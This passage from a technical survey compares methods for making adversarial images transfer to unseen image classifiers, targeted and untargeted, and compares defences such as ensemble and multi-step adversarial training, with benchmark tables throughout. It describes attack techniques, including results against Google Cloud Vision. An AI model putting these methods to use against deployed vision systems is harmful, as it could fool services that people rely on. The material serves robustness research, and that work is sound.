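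The benchmark includes no results for a general-purpose attack on the ViT, but Liu and colleagues ran several on the same eight models with the same budget and number of steps.

| Attack on ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 39.4% | 42.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| FPR | 52.3% | 52.4% |
| TGR | 53.4% | 55.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 57.7% | 60.8% |
| PGN | 68.9% | 72.4% |
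| LL2S | 77.7% | 79.9% |

PGN and EMI-FGSM both beat every transformer-specific attack in this comparison except LL2S. PGN searches for flat regions of high loss, and EMI-FGSM is a momentum attack that averages gradients at several points along its previous direction. PGN beat TGR by 12 to 15 points on images crafted on PiT-B, but it needs about 40 gradients per step at its usual setting, whereas TGR modifies a single one. The two sets of results agree closely on LL2S but differ by 18.5 points for FPR on Inception-v3, so small differences between rows mean little.

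### Shared features or better optimisation

Wei and colleagues suggest that the features and built-in assumptions of transformers and CNNs "are not as different as one might suspect". Their success rates do show that the two families share some weaknesses. Plain momentum already fools the surrogate, ViT-B/16, on 97.4% of the photographs, so later attacks can improve little there. They improve transfer by finding more perturbations that fool both the ViT and a CNN, and such perturbations would not exist if the two shared no weaknesses.

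The ablations suggest, however, that finding them depends mostly on general optimisation. Momentum improved transfer to CNNs about as much as PNA, PatchOut and the size term combined, and PGN outperformed TGR without using anything specific to transformers. TGR's principle also works without attention. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the feature maps of a CNN, ResNet-v2-152, it fooled Inception-v3 on 75.5% of the photographs, compared with 66.3% for VMI-FGSM.

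Modifying the attention gradient specifically is still worthwhile. In TGR's ablation from ViT-B/16, changing only the attention gradient raised average success on CNNs from 29.0% to 38.1%, two thirds of the full method's gain. Success on other transformers rose even more, from 56.2% to 67.4%, and PNA shows the same pattern. If attention gradients carried weaknesses peculiar to transformers, suppressing them should have made the images less effective against other transformers. These attacks therefore seem to remove something specific to the individual surrogate rather than to its architecture.

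None of these results identifies the shared features. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) targets them more directly, by perturbing the broad and medium-scale patterns that ViTs trained on the same data tend to rely on and giving less weight to gradients specific to one model. CNNs may depend on other patterns, though. All the success rates above come from attacks at 16/255, which may succeed partly because they damage the photograph in general. Repeating the ablations at 4/255 would be a stricter test of whether the two families share features.

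## Targeted attacks from undefended surrogates

In the transfer rates above, any wrong label counts as a success. When the attacker needs one particular wrong label, far fewer images transfer. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of the photographs when any error counted, but made it give the chosen label on only 13.0%.

### Why a chosen label transfers less readily

A classifier computes a logit $z_j$ for each label $j$ and answers with the label whose logit is highest. An untargeted attack succeeds on a victim if at least one wrong label overtakes the correct label $y$:

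$$z_j(x') > z_y(x') \quad \text{for some } j \ne y.$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if the target $t$ overtakes every other label:

$$z_t(x') > z_j(x') \quad \text{for every } j \ne t.$$

With 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels scores higher than the correct one, while a targeted attack needs the target label to score higher than all 999 others. The images that a model labels correctly as one class form a region that borders the regions of many other labels. An untargeted perturbation can cross any of these borders, but a targeted one has to end in the target label's region, so it transfers only if that region lies in roughly the same direction from the photograph in the victim as in the surrogate.

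*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) provided the first evidence from ImageNet. They took 100 photographs that five CNNs all labelled correctly and gave each a target label very different in meaning from the correct one. Their perturbations had a root mean square of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, more than a budget of 16/255 allows. Untargeted images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled the other four models on 77% to 82% of the photographs. ResNet-50 gave the target label for every targeted image crafted on it, but the other models did so for only 1% to 4%. On GoogLeNet, the forerunner of Inception-v3, the untargeted rate was 82% and the targeted rate was 1%.

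To see why, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one, and mapped the labels each model gave across the resulting plane. The border of the correctly labelled region was similar in all five models, which fits the high untargeted rates. Further out, the labels differed between models, even among the three ResNets. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane, so an attack that moves only along the gradient will never reach most target labels.

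Targeted attacks transferred more often when images were crafted on four of the models together and tested on the fifth. The fifth model gave the target label on 38% to 46% of the photographs if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. These perturbations were larger, with a root mean square of about 30, but enlarging the perturbations from a single surrogate had not helped. A map for one of these images showed that the held-out ResNet-101's region for the target label had nearly the same centre as the other models' regions but was much smaller, so an attack that only just crosses the surrogates' border would miss it.

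When a targeted image fails to transfer, the victim model often predicts a label close to the correct one. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) altered a picture of a dog until ResNet-50's prediction changed from "Labrador retriever" to "tennis ball". VGG-16 labelled the altered picture "golden retriever".

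### Why cross-entropy stalls and the logit loss does not

The usual targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_t$ that the surrogate gives to the target:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -(1 - p_t),$$

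and its derivative with respect to any other logit $z_j$ is $p_j$. The gradient that reaches the pixels is therefore

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = -(1-p_t)\,\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{j \ne t} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j.$$

The probabilities $p_j$ in the sum add up to $1-p_t$. As the surrogate becomes sure of the target, both terms shrink towards zero.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, dropped the logarithm of the sum and kept only the target's logit:

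$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1.$$

This derivative stays the same however confident the surrogate is, so the attack can go on raising the target's logit for hundreds of steps.

In an invented example, a surrogate has three labels: the correct one, the target and a third. During the attack, the surrogate's logit for the correct label falls from 8 at the start to 6 midway and 5 late in the attack, while its logit for the third label stays at 4. The target logit starts at 2 on both the surrogate and the victim, but rises only half as fast on the victim, where the correct label's logit stays at 8.

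| Stage | Target logit, surrogate | Target probability, surrogate | Cross-entropy derivative | Logit-loss derivative | Target logit, victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.2% | −0.998 | −1 | 2 |
| Midway | 10 | 98.0% | −0.020 | −1 | 6 |
| Late | 16 | 99.998% | −0.00002 | −1 | 9 |

Midway through the attack, the surrogate assigns the target a probability of 98%, so the cross-entropy loss can fall little further. The victim's logit is still higher for the correct label than for the target, 8 to 6. The victim's prediction changes only after the surrogate's target logit has risen well above what is needed to fool the surrogate itself.

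The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. The gradient's size matters only when the attack sums gradients over several steps before taking the sign. The standard momentum formula cancels the shrinkage by first dividing each gradient by its total size. But the pseudocode in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds the gradients without dividing them, so large early gradients can outweigh later ones. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, since cross-entropy lowers the logits of other labels as well as raising the target's.

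Experiments support using the logit loss when an attack runs for many iterations. Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make adversarial images from 1,000 photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient. The table shows the share of these images that the victim model classified as the target label.

| Victim and loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
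|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3, logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121, logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

At 20 steps, the choice of loss made little difference. Earlier researchers usually stopped there because untargeted attacks need no more, so they underestimated targeted transfer. Random resizing was also essential. Momentum or gradient smoothing alone hardly improved on the plain attack.

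Another remedy is to keep cross-entropy but divide all the logits by a constant, which stops the probability from reaching 100% so soon. In the late stage of the example, dividing by 5 would give a derivative of −0.034. In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, such an attack reached 10.9% from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, against 9.1% for the logit loss and 3.9% for plain cross-entropy. The two ways of preventing saturation help about equally, which suggests that saturation is a large part of the problem. The evidence is mixed on whether pushing rival labels down helps. Zhao and colleagues found that a loss that also pushes them down transferred consistently worse than their logit loss, but in the later comparison an attack that suppresses other high-scoring labels reached 9.9%, slightly more than the logit loss alone.

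A loss without a lower limit can outweigh a second objective added to it. The attack in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) also makes the features of a random crop resemble those of the whole image, as measured by cosine similarity. This similarity cannot exceed 1, while the logit term keeps growing, so the added objective helps less with the logit loss than with cross-entropy.

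### Which targets are reachable

Some target labels are much easier to reach than others. Zhao and colleagues ranked the labels by the model's score for each on the clean photograph. With the second-ranked label as the target, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of the images and the logit loss on 83.8%. With the lowest-ranked label, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. Targeting the second-ranked label is almost the same as an untargeted attack, and a test that uses such targets would wrongly favour cross-entropy.

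Successful targeted perturbations also tend to resemble the target. When the researchers removed the budget and started from random noise, the resulting images had recognisable features of the target class. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on features that many models learn and people can understand, whereas untargeted attacks can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. They also crafted one perturbation per label, starting from a plain grey image, and added each one to all 1,000 photographs at 16/255. On the model used to craft them, these perturbations led to the chosen label for 65.9% of the photographs with VGG-16, 22.8% with ResNet-50 and 4.7% with Inception-v3.

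Inception-v3 was the hardest model to attack from every surrogate in Zhao and colleagues' study, and it was also a poor surrogate. Only 2.9% of the images crafted on it with the logit loss made ResNet-50 predict the target class. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause is its parallel filters of several sizes and the two auxiliary classifiers used in its training, but they did not test this.

### Competing features

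Clean feature mixup (CFM) makes the target harder to reach on the surrogate, so that the perturbation cannot rely on a few features that the victim may ignore. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, first run a batch of clean photographs through the surrogate and store their features, the outputs of its intermediate layers. At every step of the attack, the program mixes some of these into the features of the adversarial images:

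$$f'_i = (1-\alpha_i) \odot f_i + \alpha_i \odot f^{\,\text{clean}}_{s_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ are the features of adversarial image $i$, $s_i$ is a clean photograph drawn at random from the batch, and $\alpha_i$ holds a random mixing ratio for each channel. If a channel has the value 10 for the adversarial image and 2 for the photograph, a ratio of 0.25 gives 8.

When $s_i$ is the same photograph, the clean features pull the prediction back towards the correct label. When $s_i$ is another photograph, they pull the prediction towards that photograph's label, as a rival targeted attack would. A perturbation that still reaches its target has to use a wider range of features. CFM mixes only at the fully connected layers and the deeper convolutional layers, each with a certain probability, because mixing everywhere would disrupt the surrogate too much. Apart from the mixing itself, CFM requires one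 extra forward pass.

Zeng and colleagues compared CFM with the plain logit attack at 16/255 with 200 steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM raised the success rate from 9.1% to 41.4% on Inception-v3 and from 70.0% to 83.3% on DenseNet-121.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes the adversarial image after the attack has finished and averages over the fine-tuning steps. For transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, this raised the success rate with cross-entropy loss from 3.9% to 13.6% and almost doubled the rate with logit loss. The results are still well short of CFM's.

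### Planting the target in many places

Zeng and colleagues trace many failures to models using different parts of the image to detect the target. Different models tend to recognise the real object in a photograph from the same area, but because the target object is absent, each model may rely on a different area to detect it. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 added marmoset features to the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 relied on the lower right to detect a marmoset. The attack failed on all three victim models.

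Their Everywhere attack therefore plants the target all over the image. At each step, the program:

- divides the current image into a 4×4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks at random;
- makes nine extra images, each showing one block in its place with the rest filled in with the dataset's average colour;
- computes the gradient that moves the full image and all nine extra images towards the target, and updates the perturbation.

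Each block should then be able to suggest the target by itself. To check this explanation, the researchers measured how much of the area important for the victim's output was also important for the surrogate's. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, the average overlap rose from 25% to 50% for Inception-v3 and from 38% to 65% for ResNet-50.

Everywhere can be added to other attacks. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, it raised the success rate of the logit attack from 9.1% to 22.3% and that of CFM from 41.4% to 55.3%. On ViT-B/16, it raised the logit attack's success rate from 2.7% to 9.2%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that working block by block suits the way a transformer processes an image. However, the surrogate has to process ten images per step instead of one, and the comparison with the baseline matched the number of steps, not computing time.

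### Learned transformations and trained generators

L2T needs little change for targeted attacks, where it lowers the loss on the target label instead of raising the loss on the correct one. A targeted run of 300 steps, rather than the usual ten, gives it more time to adjust the probabilities of its transformations. The image also has to be classified as the target under more varied transformations than in an attack that uses only one kind.

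M3D instead trains a network, called a generator, to produce the adversarial image in one pass. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from an upper limit on the attack's failure rate on the victim:

$$\text{err}(v, t) \le \text{err}(s, t) + \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \text{dis}(h, h') + \Omega.$$

The term $\text{err}$ measures how far a model is from predicting $t$ on the adversarial images, and $\text{dis}$ measures how much two models disagree on those images. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs, and $\Omega$ is a small correction for finite data. The reasoning is that if the surrogate predicts the target label and no two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree much, the victim must predict it too. Most attacks lower only the first term.

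M3D lowers both by training a generator $G$ against two classifiers, $D_1$ and $D_2$, which start as ordinary ImageNet models. The training alternates between two updates. In one, the classifiers learn to disagree as much as possible on the generator's images while still labelling clean photographs correctly. In the other, the generator learns to make both of them answer $t$ and to reduce their disagreement. If $L_a$ is the loss on the target, $L_d$ the disagreement and $L_c$ the loss on clean photographs, the updates are

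$$\min_G \; L_a + L_d, \qquad \min_{D_1, D_2} \; L_c - L_d.$$

Two networks can only approximate the largest disagreement among all good classifiers. If some good classifiers disagree on most of the images, the limit is too high to guarantee anything. The theory is therefore a reason to try the training method, but it does not predict how often the method will work.

Generators are fast once trained, but M3D needs a separate one for each target label. Generators may also need a large enough perturbation budget to draw the target class into the image. At 16/255, the success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 79.6% for TTP, an earlier generator, slightly above the logit attack's 75.9%. At 8/255, TTP's rate fell to 37.5% and the logit attack's to 44.5%.

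### Targeted and untargeted rates in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Iterative methods ran for 300 steps, 30 times as many as in the untargeted tests. The untargeted rates that the benchmark reports again include errors on clean images.

| Attack | Inception-v3, targeted | Inception-v3, untargeted | ViT, targeted | ViT, untargeted |
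|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 15.1% | 90.8% | 4.4% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | 15.3% | 94.2% | 7.2% | 59.8% |
| Logit | 19.4% | – | 2.4% | – |
| STM | 19.6% | 88.3% | 3.4% | 56.7% |
| OPS | 27.3% | 98.7% | 13.0% | 90.6% |
| Everywhere | 44.5% | – | 23.0% | – |
| CFM | 46.9% | – | 21.6% | – |
| M3D | 59.0% | – | 32.5% | – |
| L2T | 79.4% | 90.7% | 41.5% | 63.2% |

BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and STM changes its style. Both transfer well when any wrong label counts as success, but they rarely produce the chosen label.

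Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better at them, and that Everywhere is the best of the transformation attacks. But in their results L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, does far better than Everywhere on all seven undefended victims. L2T's targeted success rate is almost nine tenths of its untargeted rate on Inception-v3 and about two thirds on ViT.

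OPS keeps little more than a quarter of its success rate on Inception-v3 and a seventh on ViT. This fits the suspicion that at 16/255 it succeeds partly by damaging the photograph in general, since such damage can cause errors but cannot steer a classifier to one label out of 1,000. Part of the drop occurs because OPS's strong random changes also hindered the attack on the surrogate, ResNet-50, where it reached the target on only 84.4% of the images.

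The gap in attack success between Inception-v3 and ViT is wider for targeted attacks. L2T succeeds 1.9 times as often on Inception-v3 as on ViT, compared with 1.4 times in the untargeted test, and the logit attack succeeds eight times as often. Architecture alone doesn't explain the gap, because L2T reaches the target more often on two other transformer-based models, Swin (84.3% of images) and Visformer (93.6%), than on Inception-v3. Inception-v3 and ViT are both unusually hard to attack for undefended models, but nearly all these attacks fail almost completely on an adversarially trained model.

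Combining surrogates does not help by itself. The benchmark's basic CNN ensemble fooled ViT on 32.2% of the photographs in the untargeted test but never produced the target label in the targeted test. In Zhao and colleagues' 2020 experiments, where every attack included random resizing, the logit loss on an ensemble produced the target label on an average of 88.1% of the images after 100 steps. Each victim was a CNN closely related to one of the surrogates, which made the task much easier.

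Attacks on a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision, also removed the correct label more often than they produced the target label. The 2020 study tested 100 images crafted on an ensemble of four CNNs. The service returns up to ten labels per image. With the logit loss, the correct label disappeared from the list for 51 images, and the target appeared on it for 18.

### Why published rates for the logit loss differ

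Three studies tested the logit loss from ResNet-50 on the same set of 1,000 photographs at 16/255, but their results differ.

| | Zhao and colleagues (2020) | Zeng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Image size in pixels | 299×299 | 299×299 | 224×224 |
| Success on Inception-v3 | 9.4% | 9.1% | 19.4% |
| Success on VGG-16 | 62.7% | 61.9% | 22.8% |
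| Success on ViT | – | 2.7% | 2.4% |

The two older sets of results agree closely, so running 200 steps instead of 300 matters little. Compared with those results, the benchmark's rate is twice as high on Inception-v3 but about a third as high on VGG-16, so its attack was not uniformly stronger or weaker.

One possible cause is that both older studies combined the logit loss with random resizing, gradient smoothing and momentum, while the benchmark uses only momentum by default. Leaving out random resizing would explain the drop on VGG-16 but not the rise on Inception-v3.

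The surrogate's weights may explain that rise. The newer ResNet weights that the benchmark recommends are more robust, and slight adversarial training of a surrogate is known to improve targeted transfer. A more robust ResNet-50 would also be harder to attack, which may be partly why the benchmark's logit attack reached the target on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself. But CFM and L2T reached 99% or more on ResNet-50, so the weights cannot be the only reason for that low figure. The smaller images may matter too, since Inception-v3 was designed for 299×299 pixels.

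The choice of photographs and targets can change the rate just as much. When Zeng and colleagues replaced random targets with the least likely label for each photograph, the logit attack's success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 9.1% to 3.6%. Liu and colleagues' 2016 test was similarly strict because they chose targets far in meaning from the correct label and kept only photographs that all five models labelled correctly.

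The ranking of methods is more consistent across studies than their success rates, though the size of the advantage varies. CFM's success rate on Inception-v3 was 4.5 times that of the logit attack in Zeng and colleagues' tests and 2.4 times in the benchmark.

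## Adversarially trained victims against images crafted on undefended models

Adversarial training stops most images crafted on undefended models if the training used strong attacks and the perturbations are not much larger than those used in training. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, nine transfer attacks each changed less than 3% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50's predictions, while seven of the nine changed more than half of an undefended ResNet-50's predictions. The first adversarially trained ImageNet models were much less robust to such images because they were trained on single-step attacks.

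### One-step training and misleading gradients

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio brought adversarial training to ImageNet with a cheap attack. For each training photograph, the program finds the label $y_{LL}$ that the model considers least likely and takes one full step towards it:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(s(x), y_{LL})\big).$$

They trained an Inception-v3 this way, with perturbations of up to 16/256. It resisted one-step attacks that used its own gradients. Iterated attacks seldom transferred between models at the time, so they concluded that it would also resist images crafted on other models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that it was still vulnerable to such images.

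One-step training has two very different solutions. In the intended one, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. In the other, the loss curves so sharply around each photograph that the gradient there is nearly useless for finding a harmful perturbation, so the one-step attack produces a harmless image. The training loss is then low even though harmful perturbations still exist within the budget.

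The measurements fit the second solution. On an undefended Inception-v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack found, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the one-step attack did worse because the gradients were misleading, not because they had vanished.

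Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by using half the budget for random changes, which move the image out of the sharply curved region, and the other half for one gradient step. The table gives error rates at 16/256.

| Attack | Undefended Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
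| Two steps, own gradients | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one step, own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One step, gradient of an undefended Inception-v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adversarial training cut the excess error caused by one step along the model's own gradient by about 90%, from 47.6 points to 4.6. It cut the excess error caused by images crafted on Inception-v4 by only about a third, from 21.8 points to 14.3. A single-step attack on the trained model therefore worked better without access to its weights than with it. A random first step also worked better on this model than a first step along the gradient.

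### Ensemble adversarial training

In one-step training, the model's weights determine both the training images and the loss on them, so the model can lower its loss by making the attack worse. Tramèr and colleagues broke this link by taking some of the images from other models. Their algorithm, ensemble adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Choose a few undefended, pre-trained models and freeze their weights.
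2. For each batch of photographs, pick one source at random from the frozen models and the model in training.
3. Replace half the photographs in the batch with one-step adversarial images crafted on that source.
4. Update the model in training on the mixed batch, using the correct labels.

Distorting its own gradients does nothing to weaken the images from the frozen models, so the model has to learn to classify them.

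The test used images crafted on three models not used in the training, and on the three combined. Five attacks from each of these four sources gave 20 attacks, again at 16/256. The table shows the highest error any of them caused.

| Victim | Clean error | Worst of 20 transfer attacks | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, undefended | 22.0% | 51.2% | 29.2 points |
| Inception-v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 40.8% | 18.8 points |
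| Inception-v3, ensemble training, two frozen models | 23.6% | 34.0% | 10.4 points |
| Inception-v3, ensemble training, three frozen models | 24.2% | 33.4% | 9.2 points |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, undefended | 19.6% | 44.4% | 24.8 points |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 34.5% | 14.7 points |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble training | 20.2% | 27.0% | 6.8 points |

Ensemble training roughly halved the excess error left by one-step training. Adding a third frozen model helped little, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from crafting the training images on models other than the one being trained, not from a greater variety of images. Ensemble training gave no extra protection against an attacker with the model's weights, whose iterated gradient attacks and attacks with a random first step succeeded about as often as after one-step training.

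A theorem in the same paper shows what the method can promise. It considers a simplified version in which all the training images come from the frozen models. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R(h, A^*) \le \hat R(h, A_{\text{train}}) + \text{disc}(A_{\text{train}}, A^*) + 2\mathcal{R}_N + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the loss of model $h$ on images from a future attack $A^*$, and $\hat R$ is its average loss on the $N$ training images. The last two terms shrink as $N$ grows. The discrepancy term, disc, is small if the models that do better than others against the training attacks also tend to do better against the future attack. If a new attack works very differently, disc is large and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

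None of the five attacks in the test was designed for transfer, and plain FGSM was the strongest of them. New attacks gave different results in a competition at the NIPS 2017 conference. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on the submitted attacks and 97.9% on clean photographs. Its weights then became public, and most final entries built on it. The entry with the best worst-case result altered each image at random before passing it to this model, but its accuracy still fell to 53.6% under its most damaging attack. Some of the attacks in the final used the published weights, so the drop does not measure transfer alone.

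The momentum attack won this same competition, and later attacks combined momentum with other techniques. Djilani and colleagues report that momentum with random resizing succeeded over 40% of the time against adversarially trained models, and that random resizing with gradient smoothing succeeded about 60% of the time against defended models. These attacks appeared in 2018 and 2019, when most of the defended ImageNet models available for testing came from one-step and ensemble training, so they probably overcame these defences in particular.

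### Training on multi-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues' multi-step training uses PGD, which computes a new gradient at each step, so sharp curvature in the loss near the photograph does not misdirect the attack for long. The model can lower its training loss only by becoming more robust to perturbations found by a fairly thorough search. Each step of the search requires one additional gradient computation.

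In the 2017 experiments, adding a random start to training was not enough to protect a network against a multi-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with their random-step attack. It correctly labelled more than 90% of images from that attack but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack. They also cite a 2018 study in which models trained with ensemble training often withstood black-box attacks on small images better than models trained with multi-step attacks. The early evidence therefore favoured multi-step training against attackers who had the model's weights, but was less clear about transferred images.

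Multi-step training had not yet worked on ImageNet in 2017. By 2020, Salman and colleagues had released several ResNets trained this way, and their ResNet-50 has 34.96% accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that use the model's weights. With these networks, researchers could test transfer on victims whose robustness does not depend on misleading gradients.

### Thirteen attacks at 4/255

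*RobustBlack* is the broadest such test. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs at 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks: the momentum attack, four of its variants, ADMIX, UAP, GHOST and LGV. ADMIX blends in small portions of other photographs, UAP adds one perturbation to every photograph, and GHOST randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects 40 sets of weights as it does so. In the first experiment, all nine used an undefended WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of ResNet-50, as the surrogate.

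The other four attacks query the victim. Square and SignFlip use only its outputs, while BASES and TREMBA combine queries with several undefended surrogates. The next table shows the share of predictions that each attack changed on an undefended ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one.

| Attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Undefended, 16/255 | Adversarially trained, 16/255 |
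|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | 8.9% | 1.0% | 70.8% | 9.9% |
| Momentum (MI) | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| GHOST | 64.5% | 1.7% | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| Diverse inputs (DI) | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| Variance tuning (VMI) | 66.8% | 1.7% | 94.8% | 12.7% |
| ADMIX | 77.9% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 14.2% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| Gradient smoothing (TI) | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
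| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 99.6% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

The measure also counts changes from one wrong label to another, so the attacks raised the error rate by even less than these percentages. Another table in the paper gives 2.9% instead of 1.3% for LGV on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but both are small.

*RobustBlack* illustrates its main result with LGV's fall from 87.39% to 2.17%. The first figure is for an undefended ResNet-50 and the second for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, so the models differ in both architecture and training. Both figures used an undefended WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate. Comparing an undefended and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 is fairer, and the drop is just as steep.

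An attack's strength on undefended models did not always carry over to the defended one. Gradient smoothing was the second-weakest attack on the undefended ResNet-50 at both budgets, but at 16/255 it changed more of the defended model's predictions than any other transfer attack. Smoothing removes fine detail from the perturbation, and such detail apparently affects adversarially trained models less.

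Extra computation made little difference. At 16/255, taking five times as many steps raised the momentum attack's success on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 10.5% to 12.7% and LGV's from 15.2% to 16.4%. At 4/255, BASES and TREMBA changed only 2.6% and 5.2% of the model's predictions, even when Djilani and colleagues gave them four times their usual computation. Square, which needs no surrogate, changed 16.1%, so the defended model had many more weaknesses within that perturbation limit than the transferred images exploited.

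### White-box robustness as a guide to transfer

Djilani and colleagues then tested nine defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Three are the ResNets of Salman and colleagues. Four come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which combined adversarial training with larger models, pre-training and heavy data augmentation. Another is a small ViT with convolutional layers in place of the usual patch-cutting step. The last mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained Swin-L and an undefended ConvNeXtV2-L.

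| Victim | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Momentum, 4/255 | LGV, 4/255 | Momentum, 16/255 | LGV, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 15.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| ViT-S with convolutions | 34.8% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
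| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 25.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 9.2% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack can stand in for robustness to black-box attacks. This holds fairly well over the whole range of models, as AutoAttack's success falls by about half from ResNet-18 to Swin-L, and so does LGV's at 4/255. The link is weak among models of similar robustness. ResNet-50 resists AutoAttack better than ResNet-18 but was slightly more vulnerable to both transfer attacks at 4/255, and the four models by Liu and colleagues can hardly be ranked. A rate of 0.4% is only about 20 of the 5,000 photographs. The nine models also come from four research teams, so differences between training recipes could explain much of the trend.

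The mixed model is the clearest exception. AutoAttack succeeded on it least often, but at 4/255 the momentum attack changed more of its predictions than any other model's in the table. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the cause is its undefended half, which resembles the attackers' surrogates. They say the pattern holds at larger budgets, but their figures only partly support this. At 16/255, the momentum attack changed 6.2% of the mixed model's predictions, more than for the four models by Liu and colleagues but far fewer than for the three ResNets.

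### The adversarially trained model in the 2026 benchmark

The 2026 benchmark adds many newer attacks, at the larger budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues describe their adversarially trained victim only by citing *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which revived one-step training by starting each FGSM step from a random point. The victim is probably that paper's ResNet-50. The benchmark doesn't report the victim's training budget or its clean error, and the success rates include that error.

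The clean error of the benchmark's victim is probably between 30% and 38%, and the table gives the excess error for both values. The weakest attack, a generator called ADA, left the victim with an error of 38.4%, so the clean error is unlikely to be much higher than that. The lower limit depends on how many predictions an attack changes, since it can add error only by changing them. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, the momentum attack at 16/255 changed about 11% of the predictions of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The same attack left the benchmark's victim with an error of 40.6%, so if this victim is about as robust, its clean error is at least 29% or 30%.

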